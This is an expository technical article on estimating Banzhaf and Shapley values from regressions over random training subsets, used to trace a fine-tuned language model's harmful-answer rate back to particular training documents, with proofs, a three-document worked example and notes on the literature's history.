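# Estimating Banzhaf and Shapley values by regression on random training subsets, to trace a model's safety-relevant outputs to its training documents

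## What is being measured: training subsets, outputs and document weights

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training data. In AI safety, it is usually needed after something has gone wrong. For example, a company might fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a few thousand of its own documents, then find that the new model answers harmful requests that the old one refused. The company would then want to know which documents are responsible.

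One way to trace a model's harmful answers to its training documents is to retrain the model many times, each time on a random subset of the documents, and record how often each resulting model gives a harmful answer. The next step is to fit a linear regression that predicts this rate from which documents were included. The regression gives each document a weight, which is positive if harmful answers tend to be more common when the document is included and negative if they tend to be rarer. When each document has a 50% chance of being included, the weights estimate the Banzhaf value, a quantity from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve and how much each player contributes. A different weighting of the subsets gives the better-known Shapley value.

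### Units, outcomes and marginal effects

A unit is a document, or a large group of documents, that is either included in the training set or left out as a whole. In most of the experiments in *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) valued single training examples, but in one they valued each of 22 British health centres that had supplied patient records, and found that the Nottingham centre's records made a model worse at predicting colon cancer. For a language model, a unit might be a single web page or everything that came from one contractor.

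Let N be the set of all units and n their number. The outcome function v(S) is the measured output of a model trained on a subset S of the units, averaged over training noise. Training noise is the variation between models that share the same training data and differ only in their random seeds. Most of the literature on data valuation takes v to be accuracy on a test set, so a high Shapley or Banzhaf value indicates a useful document. The mathematics does not depend on that choice, and if v is instead the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers, a high value indicates a document that raises that percentage. In fine-tuning, the output for the empty set, v(∅), is the percentage for the original model, which need not be zero.

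Adding unit i to a subset S that lacks it changes the outcome by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

which is the marginal effect of i on S. A document has a separate marginal effect for each subset of the other documents, 2ⁿ⁻¹ in all, and they can differ a great deal. A page of instructions for making a weapon may matter a lot in a training set that contains nothing similar and hardly at all in one that contains fifty such pages. To give the document a single number, one has to choose which marginal effects to count and how heavily.

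The simplest choice is to count only one. The leave-one-out effect is the marginal effect of a unit when all the others are present:

v(N) − v(N without i).

The Banzhaf value counts every marginal effect equally:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum, over all subsets S without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight. For each size s from 0 to n − 1, the marginal effect of i is averaged over all subsets of s other units, and the Shapley value is the plain average of those n averages. A subset with s units therefore gets the weight 1/n divided by the number of ways to pick s units out of n − 1. Equivalently, the Shapley value is the average change when i joins, if all the units are added one at a time in random order. Shapley (1967) used this version in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*.

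The Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight. With many documents, these weightings are very different because most subsets are middling in size. About 96 per cent of all subsets of 100 documents contain between 40 and 60 of them. The Banzhaf value of a 101st document therefore depends almost entirely on its effect when added to sets of those sizes. The Shapley value gives those sizes only about a fifth of the weight, and the rest goes to smaller and larger sets.

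All of these are semivalues, averages of marginal effects in which a subset's weight depends only on its size. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, write them in one formula,

value of i = the sum, over all subsets S without i, of p(|S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of units in S and the weights, added up over all the subsets, come to 1. Setting p to 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ everywhere gives the Banzhaf value. Setting it to 1 for the subset that holds all the other units, and to 0 elsewhere, gives the leave-one-out effect.

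Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, showed that every semivalue that works consistently for any number of players comes from a probability distribution over a number t between 0 and 1. The semivalue of unit i is the expected marginal effect of adding i to a random subset, which is formed by drawing t and then including each of the other units independently with probability t. If t is always one half, this is the Banzhaf value. If every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is the Shapley value, and if t is always 1, it is the leave-one-out effect. When models are trained on random subsets, t is the inclusion fraction, the share of the documents that goes into each run, so choosing a semivalue means choosing how large the training subsets should be.

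### An example with three documents

Suppose that a fine-tuning set has three documents. A and B are near-duplicates, both full of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. C is full of refusals. Someone trains models on all eight subsets, with enough seeds for each to average out the noise, and measures these rates:

| Training documents | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
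|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Either of the two harmful documents is enough to bring the rate to 60 per cent, and the second one adds nothing. The refusals pull the rate down to 20, whether one harmful document is present or both. Subtracting gives four marginal effects for each document, and from them the values, in percentage points:

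| Document | Marginal effects | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 alone, 0 with B, 20 with C, 0 with both | 0 | 20 | 23.3 |
| B | 60 alone, 0 with A, 20 with C, 0 with both | 0 | 20 | 23.3 |
| C | 0 alone, −40 with A, −40 with B, −40 with both | −40 | −30 | −26.7 |

The Banzhaf value of A is (60 + 0 + 20 + 0)/4 = 20. The Shapley value weights the subsets with no other document and with both others by one third each, and the two subsets with a single other document by one sixth each. For A, this gives 60/3 + 0/6 + 20/6 + 0/3 = 23.3.

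Leave-one-out gives A and B effects of zero, even though they cause the harmful answers. Removing either one from the full set leaves the other, so the rate stays at 20 per cent. The rate falls to zero only when both are removed, which leave-one-out never tests. The result looks even worse in a realistic training set. If we add a thousand gardening documents that have no effect on the rate in any combination, their leave-one-out effects are also zero. A and B then can't be distinguished from them, and C is the only document that seems to have anything to do with harmful answers. The Banzhaf and Shapley values of A, B and C, however, do not change, and the gardening documents get values of zero.

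The leave-one-out effect of A correctly shows that deleting A and nothing else would not help. A Banzhaf value of 20 does not guarantee that this deletion would help either. But people who ask which documents are responsible are seldom asking about the effect of deleting a single document, and large text collections contain many near-duplicates.

Economists had already met the same difficulty. In one of Shapley's examples, some people in a market own a left glove and others own a right glove. A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, removing either right glove still leaves a pair, so each right glove has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Under perfect competition, its price also falls to zero. The Shapley value gives each owner of a right glove a sixth of a dollar and the owner of the left glove two thirds.

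Experiments with real data give similar results, although they measure accuracy and use models that are small by current standards. Ghorbani and Zou mixed mislabelled examples into three datasets and inspected the data from the lowest value upwards. Ranking by Shapley value found the bad labels early in all three. Ranking by leave-one-out did reasonably well on a logistic regression, but only about as well as random inspection on the other two models. Kwon and Zou (2021) investigated why in *Beta Shapley*. They flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the points in training sets of 200 and compared the average marginal effects of clean and mislabelled points at each subset size, of which leave-one-out uses only the largest. The gap was wide in small subsets, but above about 150 points the two groups overlapped in all the datasets they plotted, since one more example makes little difference to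 a model that already has plenty.

Kwon and Zou conclude that small subsets deserve more weight than the Shapley value gives them. That seems sound for accuracy, but it may not hold for harmful answers. Document C has no effect on its own, because without A or B there is nothing for the refusals to suppress. An average that gave heavy weight to small subsets would therefore miss most of C's effect.

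### Which conditions the values satisfy

Game theorists usually justify a value by listing conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable one should meet. Four matter here.

- Null player: a unit that changes the outcome by the same amount c whatever else is present gets the value c. If it never changes anything, it gets zero.
- Symmetry: two units that have the same effect on every subset containing neither of them get the same value.
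- Linearity: if an outcome is a weighted sum of other outcomes, each unit's value for it is the same weighted sum of its values for the others.
- Efficiency: the values of all the units add up to v(N) − v(∅).

A harmful-answer rate over 200 test prompts is the average of 200 outcomes, one per prompt. Because Banzhaf and Shapley values are linear in the output, a document's value for the rate is the average of its values for the individual prompts. An investigator can compute the values for each prompt from the same training runs and see whether a document raises the rate on all kinds of questions or only on questions about, say, drugs.

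The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. The Banzhaf value satisfies all but efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou leave out efficiency and claim that the other three conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant, which is too strong because the Banzhaf value also meets those three. In the example, the rate is 20 per cent with the full training set and 0 with no documents. The Shapley values add up to that difference, 23.3 + 23.3 − 26.7 = 20, while the Banzhaf values add up to 10.

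How much this loss matters depends on the purpose, as the history of the two values helps show. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a solution for games in which players win something together, and game theorists have mostly read it as each player's expected share of a fixed prize. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, proposed his in 1965 to measure a legislator's power by counting the combinations of other votes in which that legislator's vote decides the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this idea back to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose that later writers had forgotten, and they complain that much of the literature since then has confused influence with a share of a prize. Shares must add up to the whole, but influence doesn't have to, because many people may hold a decisive ballot in a vote that one ballot would tip, and nobody holds one in a landslide.

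In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou, and separately Jia, Dao and colleagues in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, proposed using the Shapley value for training data. Wang and Jia proposed the Banzhaf value in *Data Banzhaf* (2022). Jia and colleagues were building a market with a large American hospital in which patients would earn money when analysts trained models on their records. Such a market needs efficiency, because the money paid out has to equal the money paid in. An investigator studying a model's harmful-answer rate only needs to rank the documents to decide which to read first, so their values don't have to add up to the rate.

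Kwon and Zou argue for dropping the condition because, if every Shapley value is doubled, the values no longer add up to the total but the ranking stays the same. Wang and Jia repeat the argument. It is correct about rescaling, but the Banzhaf value is not a rescaled Shapley value. With three units the two always give the same ranking, because they differ only by a constant added to every unit (3.3 points in the example), but with four units the rankings can differ. Suppose that training on document D alone produces a rate 15 points higher than training on document E alone. When exactly one of two other documents is added, the rate is 10 points higher with E than with D, and when both are added, the rates are equal. D's Shapley value is then 1.7 points higher than E's, but its Banzhaf value is 1.25 points lower. The choice of value can therefore change which document an investigator reads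 first, so the case for the Banzhaf value needs more support than the claim that totals do not matter.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to 100 per cent is misleading, as Felsenthal and Machover show. If a motion needs three votes and only three of a committee's four members have one, each of the three decides the outcome in a quarter of the ways the others can split between yes and no, and holds a third of the rescaled power. If the fourth member also gets a vote, each original voter is decisive more often, in three eighths of the cases, but their rescaled share falls to a quarter. Rescaled document weights would have the same defect, because a document's share can shrink while its effect grows.

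The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency but has a property called 2-efficiency. If two units are merged into one that is included or left out as a whole, the merged unit's value is the sum of the two separate values. If A and B in the example are merged, the pair has a Banzhaf value of (60 + 20)/2 = 40, which is 20 + 20. Its Shapley value is also 40, less than the 46.7 that A and B total as separate documents. 2-efficiency is convenient when treating every document as its own unit would take too much computation, but it covers only the merged units. The Banzhaf value of C moves from −30 to −20, because training sets with just one of the two harmful documents no longer occur. Grouping also makes leave-one-out detect the pair's effect, which it measures as 20, but one has to know beforehand that A and B belong together.

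### A training procedure and a single model

The 20 per cent for the full training set in the example is an average. Two models trained on A, B and C with different seeds might give 14 and 26 per cent, a difference the data cannot explain because both models had the same data. Everything defined so far describes what a training procedure produces, on average, when a new model is trained on a given subset.

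The person who asks which documents are responsible usually has one particular model in front of them. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions with a standard decomposition. Let Y(S) be the harmful-answer rate of a single model trained on S, so that v(S) is the average of Y(S) over seeds, and let g(S) be any prediction made from the list of documents alone. The expected squared error of the prediction is then

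(g(S) − v(S))² + the variance of Y(S) over seeds.

A better regression can reduce the squared difference between g(S) and v(S) but not the variance, which Ilyas and Engstrom call irreducible because no method can predict it from the choice of training documents alone.

They also describe a way to ask about one model, which is to fix everything random in the training run, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that each subset produces exactly one model. The variance is then zero, and there is a definite answer to what this model would have been like without document A. Averaging such answers over many seeds gives the answer for the training procedure, but the answer for a single model can differ from that average. If a company's procedure yields harmful answers 20 per cent of the time on average and the model it released does so 45 per cent of the time, document weights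 estimated across seeds apply to the 20 per cent average. Investigating the other 25 points would require repeating the original run with documents removed and all else held fixed, which is possible only if somebody kept the seed and the data order.

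## Why a least-squares fit gives the Banzhaf value, and which weighting gives the Shapley value

The Banzhaf value is an average over pairs of training sets that differ in one document. A regression uses a list of training subsets with the harmful-answer rate for each, without pairing them. If the list covers all 2ⁿ subsets, the regression's document weights are exactly the Banzhaf values. This is true of every outcome function, even one in which the documents' effects are not additive.

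A document's weight in the regression is its slope. We use "slope" to avoid confusion with the weights we will soon give the training subsets.

### The proof

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, give a short proof that relies on a convenient way of coding inclusion. Let zᵢ(S) be +1/2 if the subset S contains unit i and −1/2 if it does not. The regression predicts the output for S as

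b₀ + b₁z₁(S) + b₂z₂(S) + … + bₙzₙ(S),

and least squares picks the intercept b₀ and the slopes b₁ to bₙ that minimise the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ subsets.

Write the codes as a table A with one row per subset and one column per unit. Take the columns of two different units, multiply them row by row and add up the products. Half of the subsets contain both units or neither, and each of these contributes +1/4. The other half contain exactly one of the two, and each contributes −1/4. The total is zero, which is what it means for two columns to be orthogonal. A column multiplied by itself gives 1/4 in every row, or 2ⁿ⁻² in total. In matrix notation,

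AᵀA = 2ⁿ⁻² I,

where I is the identity matrix. Each column also sums to zero, because exactly half of all subsets contain any given unit, so the columns are orthogonal to the intercept too.

At the least-squares solution, the derivative of the squared error with respect to bᵢ is zero, which means that

the sum, over all S, of zᵢ(S) × [v(S) − b₀ − b₁z₁(S) − … − bₙzₙ(S)] = 0.

Orthogonality removes the intercept and every slope except bᵢ from this equation and leaves

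2ⁿ⁻² × bᵢ = the sum, over all S, of zᵢ(S) × v(S).

The right-hand side is half the total output of the subsets with i, minus half the total output of the subsets without i. Dividing by 2ⁿ⁻² gives

bᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × [the sum of v(S) over subsets with i − the sum of v(S) over subsets without i].

Of the 2ⁿ subsets, half contain unit i and half do not, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of each. The slope bᵢ is therefore the mean output of the models trained with i minus the mean output of the models trained without it. We can pair each subset S that lacks i with S ∪ {i}, so that every subset is in exactly one pair. The difference in output within a pair is the marginal effect of adding i to S. So bᵢ is the sum of these marginal effects divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf value.

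The proof does not assume that effects are linear, since v can be any function of the subset. If the documents interact, the regression's predictions will be wrong for some subsets, but each slope is still the document's average marginal effect. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, compare the fit with the tangent plane to a curved surface. A tangent plane has the same height and gradients as the surface at one point. The fitted function has the same average output as v, and the same average marginal effect for each document, over all the subsets.

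Most software codes inclusion as 1 and exclusion as 0. Compared with the ±1/2 coding, this shifts every column by 1/2, which changes the intercept but not the slopes. With the ±1/2 coding, the intercept can be dropped without affecting the slopes, as Liu and colleagues do. The 0/1 coding needs an intercept, because its columns are not orthogonal and the slopes change without one.

### The fit for three documents

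In the example with two near-duplicate harmful documents, A and B, and a document of refusals, C, the four models trained with A average 40 per cent harmful answers and the four trained without it average 20. The slope of A is therefore 20, and so is that of B. The models trained with C average 15 per cent and those without it 45, so its slope is −30. The mean of all eight rates is 30. In 0/1 coding the intercept is this mean minus half the sum of the slopes, which is 25, and the prediction is

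25 + 20 if A is included + 20 if B is included − 30 if C is included.

| Training documents | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate (%) | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Predicted rate (%) | 25 | 45 | 45 | −5 | 65 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Residual | −25 | +15 | +15 | +5 | −5 | +5 | +5 | −15 |

These slopes match the Banzhaf values computed earlier from the marginal effects. Fitting the same data in 0/1 coding without an intercept would give 32.5, 32.5 and −17.5 instead. The intercept is easy to omit by mistake here, because the rate with no documents is zero and an intercept of 25 looks wrong.

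The predictions are not very good. The fit gives the original model a harmful-answer rate of 25 per cent, and gives the model trained only on refusals a rate of −5 per cent, which is impossible. R-squared, the share of the variance in the eight rates that the fit explains, is 0.71. The slopes are still exact, because this regression uses every subset and so has no sampling error. A low R-squared in such a fit means that much of the documents' effect depends on which other documents are in the subset.

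Writing the outcome as a polynomial shows where the slopes and the residuals come from. Let A, B and C stand for 1 when the document is present and 0 when it is absent. The eight rates are then

60A + 60B − 60AB − 40AC − 40BC + 40ABC.

The term −60AB means that A and B together produce 60 points less than the sum of what each produces alone. Hammer and Holzman show that in the best linear fit, a term involving k units adds its coefficient, divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹, to the slope of each of those units. The overlap between A and B therefore lowers each of their slopes by 30. With all terms included, the slope is 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 for A and −20 − 20 + 10 = −30 for C.

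*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that the variance left unexplained by the best linear fit, its mean squared residual, is a sum of squared terms, one for each group of two or more units. In the example, the variance of the eight rates is 600, and the slopes explain 425 of it. Of the remaining 175, the overlap between the near-duplicates A and B accounts for 100, more than half. The pair A and C, the pair B and C, and the group of all three account for 25 each.

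### Including documents with a probability other than one half

Sampling all subsets with equal probability is the same as including each document independently with probability 1/2. An experimenter who wants larger training sets can instead include each document with a higher probability p, such as 0.9. Some subsets are then much more likely to be drawn than others, and the regression minimises the expected squared error under this distribution.

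Much of the proof carries over. Code inclusion as xᵢ = 1 and exclusion as xᵢ = 0. Because the units enter independently, their columns are uncorrelated, and each slope is the covariance of xᵢ with the output divided by the variance of xᵢ. The variance is p(1 − p). The covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean output with i and the mean output without it. The factor cancels, so

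bᵢ = mean output with i − mean output without i,

just as before. Independence also means that the other documents have the same distribution whether i is present or not. The difference in means is therefore the average marginal effect of i on a random subset in which each other unit appears with probability p. In the terms of Dubey and colleagues, this is the semivalue in which t is always equal to p. Game theorists call it a weighted Banzhaf value.

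Of the three documents, A and B each have a slope of 60 − 100p + 40p², and C has a slope of −80p + 40p².

| Inclusion probability | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of A, and of B | 50.4 | 37.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Slope of C | −7.6 | −17.5 | −30 | −37.5 | −39.6 |
| R-squared | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

As p approaches 1, the slopes approach the leave-one-out effects of 0, 0 and −40, so the two harmful documents, A and B, appear to have almost no effect. R-squared is highest at p = 0.9, where the fit is least useful for finding them. At that probability, A and B are rarely both missing from a run, so nearly all the variation in the rate comes from C, and a linear function describes that variation easily. Choosing an inclusion probability because it gives the best fit would therefore be a mistake.

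Something similar happens with real training data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, poisoned part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, so that models would mislabel a chosen test image. They trained models on random subsets of widely different sizes and recorded the score each model gave to the wrong label. Removing up to half of the data at random made no difference to that score, which changed only as the subsets went from about 10 to 50 per cent of the data. A regression on subsets containing 90 per cent of the data would therefore have attributed nothing to any image. Even including each image with probability one half puts almost every subset at the edge of the range where the score stays constant.

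Each unit can have its own inclusion probability, as *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows, building on work by Guoli Ding and colleagues. A unit's slope is still its average marginal effect, which depends on the other units' probabilities but not on its own. To test a suspect document, an investigator could include it in half of the runs, for a balanced comparison, and include everything else in 90 per cent of them.

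If the probabilities are unequal, however, the values are no longer symmetric. Suppose the investigator includes A and C in half of the runs and B in 90 per cent. The slope of A is then 4 and that of B is 20, although the two documents do the same thing. The slopes differ because A usually joins a set that already contains B, while B joins a set that contains A only half of the time. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the values treat interchangeable units alike for every outcome function only if all the probabilities are equal.

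Practitioners often add a penalty on large slopes to the squared error, and Saunshi and colleagues work out its effect for any p when the data are unlimited. A ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, divides every slope by the same factor and so preserves the ranking. A lasso penalty, proportional to the sum of their absolute sizes, moves every slope towards zero by the same amount and sets to zero those that would cross it. Neither penalised fit returns the values themselves, although one can recover them from the ridge fit by multiplying its slopes by the factor that divided them.

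### Training subsets of a fixed size

Drawing subsets of exactly k of the n documents gives every model the same amount of data, but the regression can then determine only the differences between slopes. The inclusion codes in every run add up to k, so adding 5 to every slope and subtracting 5k from the intercept changes no prediction. Both sets of slopes therefore fit the data equally well.

Those differences still have a clear meaning. Consider units i and j, and let the fit vary by raising the slope of i while lowering that of j by the same amount. This affects only the subsets that contain exactly one of the two. Such subsets come in pairs, R ∪ {i} and R ∪ {j}, where R is a set of k − 1 other units. At the least-squares solution, the measured differences within these pairs must add up to the same total as the predicted ones. Every predicted difference is bᵢ − bⱼ, and therefore

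bᵢ − bⱼ = the average, over all R of size k − 1, of [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j})].

This is the average effect of swapping j for i and keeping everything else.

With subsets of two documents, the example has only three possible training sets. The rate is 60 for A and B together and 20 for each of the other two pairs. Replacing C with A in a set that also contains B raises the rate from 20 to 60, so the slope of A is 40 points above that of C. Replacing B with A changes nothing, so A and B have equal slopes. Slopes of 40, 40 and 0 for A, B and C fit these data perfectly, which would mean that A and B are harmful and the refusals in C are irrelevant. Slopes of 0, 0 and −40 fit just as well, but would mean that A and B are irrelevant and the refusals are protective. More runs with two-document subsets could not show which is right, however many were done.

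Software will usually still return a single answer. A small ridge penalty on the slopes, for example, selects the solution in which they add up to zero, here about 13.3, 13.3 and −26.7. A negative slope in such a fit shows only that a document raises the rate by less than the average document does, so some documents would get negative slopes even if every document were harmful. This doesn't affect the order in which to read the documents, but anyone who wants to know whether a document raises or lowers the rate has to vary the size of the training sets or use other information.

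### Weights that give the Shapley value

The swap calculation also shows how to get the Shapley value from a regression. In the earlier four-document example, replacing E with D changed the rate by 15 points with no other document present, by −10 with only one of the other two present (whichever it was), and by 0 with both. The Banzhaf value weights these four differences equally, which put D 1.25 points below E. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each number of other documents present (zero, one or two), which put D 1.7 points above E.

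A regression can count the sizes equally if each subset has a suitable weight in the sum of squared errors. For units i and j, and subsets of size s that contain exactly one of them, there are C(n − 2, s − 1) possible sets of companions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m. Giving each such subset the weight

w(s) = 1 / C(n − 2, s − 1)

makes every size count the same. With four documents the weights are 1 for single documents, 1/2 for pairs and 1 for triples, and the slope of D exceeds that of E by (15 − 5 − 5 + 0)/3, the Shapley difference.

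These weights settle the differences between slopes but not their level. The efficiency condition supplies the level. The full recipe, which Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988), in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*, published, is to minimise

the sum, over all S other than ∅ and N, of w(|S|) × [v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of bᵢ over i in S]²

subject to b₁ + … + bₙ = v(N) − v(∅). The solution is the Shapley value. With three documents all the weights equal 1, so the constraint alone accounts for the 3.3 points by which each document's Shapley value exceeds its Banzhaf value in the example. Hammer and Holzman prove that imposing the constraint on an equally weighted fit always moves every slope by the same amount. With more than three documents, such a shift is generally not enough to produce the Shapley value.

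Kernel SHAP, a popular method for explaining a single prediction by the features of the input, uses these weights. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives their usual form, (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], which is w(s) divided by n and so leads to the same solution. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2018) mistakenly gives the reciprocal of w(s), C(n − 2, s − 1). Using that formula would put D 4.2 points below E.

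The Shapley weights favour very small and very large subsets. Multiplying w(s) by the number of subsets of size s gives that size a total weight proportional to 1/[s(n − s)]. With 100 documents, about a fifth of the weight falls on training sets that contain only one document or all but one. Only 8 per cent falls on sets of 40 to 60 documents, compared with 96 per cent in the equally weighted regression. The two values therefore need very different training runs, and many of the runs for the Shapley value use almost no data.

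*The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) extended the method to all semivalues. If p(s) is again the weight that a semivalue gives to a marginal effect on a subset of size s, the swap calculation shows that the regression should give subsets of size s the weight p(s − 1) + p(s). The weight has two terms because replacing j with i alongside R affects the comparison of the two units twice, once through their marginal effects on R and once through their marginal effects on R plus the other unit. For the Banzhaf value the weights are equal, and for leave-one-out all the weight is on training sets that lack one document.

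The resulting slopes differ from the semivalue by the same amount for every unit. Removing this shift requires knowing the sum of the values. For the Shapley value, efficiency makes the sum equal to v(N) − v(∅), so computing it takes only two outputs. For most other semivalues the sum has to be estimated, and Witter and colleagues point out that this adds another source of error. The Banzhaf value avoids this problem because its regression needs no constraint.

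Lin and colleagues' method avoids the constraint for other semivalues too. It draws a new probability p for each training run and includes each document with that probability. Drawing p uniformly from 0 to 1 corresponds to the Shapley value, but an ordinary regression on these runs does not return that value. Runs with a high p tend to include more documents, so the inclusion columns are correlated, and middling values of p have too much influence on the slopes. In the four-document example, an ordinary regression would put D only 0.5 points above E.

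The remedy is to code each document according to the run's p, as 1/p if it is included and −1/(1 − p) if it is excluded. The columns are then uncorrelated, and multiplying each slope by the average of 1/[p(1 − p)] gives the average marginal effect with its level intact. That multiplier is infinite if p can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as it must for the exact Shapley value. Lin and colleagues therefore use a grid of probabilities or a distribution with little weight near 0 and 1, which gives a semivalue close to the Shapley value.

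All the documents in a run must share the same p. Marichal and Mathonet show that if each document instead has its own probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is the Banzhaf value again. This is because each document is then present half of the time, independently of the others, as if by a fair coin toss.

### Who proved it first

Liu and colleagues say their regression is the first to return the Banzhaf values of an arbitrary outcome function. According to them, Hammer and Holzman's 1992 result covered only binary, monotone functions, whose output is always 0 or 1 and never falls when a unit is added. If so, that result would not apply to a harmful-answer rate, which is not binary and can fall when a document of refusals is added.

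Hammer and Holzman's theorem applies to any function that assigns a real number to each subset, and the proof places no other condition on it. The paper's running example is 8 when no unit is present and falls to 7 when the first one joins, so it is neither binary nor monotone. Only a corollary is restricted to voting games, in which every coalition either wins or loses. Banzhaf devised his index for such games, and the corollary is the only formal result in the paper that mentions him, which is probably why the theorem has been misread as limited to voting games.

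Marichal and Mathonet had correctly described the theorem as a result about arbitrary functions of this kind, as had Faigle and Grabisch. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods for explaining predictions, had also proved the identity for general games, four years before *Kernel Banzhaf*. Witter, Liu and Musco, who wrote *Kernel Banzhaf* with four others, credit the regression to Hammer and Holzman in their later paper. The new parts of *Kernel Banzhaf* are its method for solving the regression approximately from a small sample of subsets and its bounds on that method's error.

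Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced datamodels to machine learning in 2022, suggested that the slopes estimate average marginal effects. Ilyas's group proved this only for an inclusion probability of one half with a ridge penalty, as Saunshi and colleagues note. Saunshi and colleagues then proved it for every probability, apparently unaware that both Ding's group and Marichal and Mathonet had already solved the same regression problem in terms of games and random variables.

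Hammer and Holzman trace the idea to electrical engineering. In 1961 R. P. Coleman derived the best linear approximation to a switching function, which describes a circuit whose inputs and output are each on or off. In 1965, the year of Banzhaf's article, K. R. Kaplan and R. O. Winder observed that Coleman's coefficients were the same as the Chow parameters, which engineers already used to classify such circuits. Hammer and Holzman regard that observation as essentially equivalent to their corollary about voting.

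## Estimating the weights from a limited number of training runs

With 100 documents there are about 10³⁰ possible training subsets. An experimenter who can train only a few thousand models has to estimate the Banzhaf values from m random subsets and the resulting outputs. Several methods can turn those outputs into n estimates, and one can have ten times the error of another with the same number of runs. To compare them, we assume for now that there is no training noise, so every run gives v(S) exactly and all the error comes from the choice of subsets.

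The earlier example had two near-duplicate harmful documents, A and B, and a document of refusals, C. We now add 97 gardening documents that never change the rate, and assume a budget of 2,000 training runs, or 20 per document.

### One document at a time

The obvious method, separate Monte Carlo, copies the definition of the Banzhaf value. For document i, draw a random subset S of the other documents, train one model on S and another on S ∪ {i}, and record the difference. After r such pairs,

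estimate for i = (1/r) × the sum, over the r sampled subsets, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Each document needs its own pairs of runs, so m runs provide only r = m/(2n) pairs per document, which is ten here. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the document's marginal effects divided by r. The marginal effect of A is 60, 0, 20 or 0 points with equal probability, so its variance is 600. The standard error, or typical error, is therefore √(600/10) ≈ 7.7 points, compared with a true value of 20. A gardening document's marginal effect is always zero, so its estimate has no error.

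Wang and Jia prove that, to bring the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below ε, this method needs a number of runs that grows in proportion to n² log n.

### Using every run for every document

Wang and Jia's alternative, maximum sample reuse, applies the difference of means derived earlier to the sampled runs:

estimate for i = mean output of the runs with i − mean output of the runs without i.

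Each run now contributes to all n estimates. When about half of the runs contain i, the variance is roughly

(4/m) × [variance of v − (Banzhaf value of i)²/4],

where the variance of v is taken over all subsets and equals 600 in the example. This gives a standard error of 1.0 point for A, far better than 7.7. A gardening document does worse than before, with a standard error of 1.1 points, because the runs that contain it may happen to include A or B more often than the runs that lack it.

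The number of runs needed for a given total error now grows as n log n. If the aim is only to get each estimate within ε of its true value, it grows as log n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, if the runs split evenly, about 8,500 are enough to get the values of 1,000 documents all within 5 points with 95 per cent probability, and about 14,000 are enough for a million documents. But hardly any single document in a million is likely to move the rate by as much as 5 points, so that accuracy would not be of much use.

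In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) analyse a close relative of this method that multiplies each run's output by +2 if the run contains i and by −2 if it does not, then averages the results. They prove that the number of runs it needs for a given total error is proportional to n, without the factor of log n. It does worse in practice because its error depends on the size of the outputs and not only on how much they vary, so adding 30 points to every output would make it less accurate. In the example, its standard error for A is 1.7 points. Li and colleagues remark that slightly biased estimators, such as the difference of means, often beat unbiased ones, and that there had been no theoretical explanation for this.

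A plain difference of means can estimate a value if and only if the weight on a marginal effect changes by the same factor each time the subset grows by one unit (Li and Yu, 2024, *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*). The weighted Banzhaf values meet this condition for any inclusion probability, but the Shapley value does not. Wang and Jia's statement that only the Banzhaf value can be estimated this way is therefore a little too strong.

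There are ways around this for other semivalues. In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu (2024) compare the runs of each size s that contain i with the runs of size s − 1 that do not, then average the differences over s using the weights the semivalue requires. The same runs can then be used to estimate many semivalues. For the Shapley value, the number of runs needed grows as n log n.

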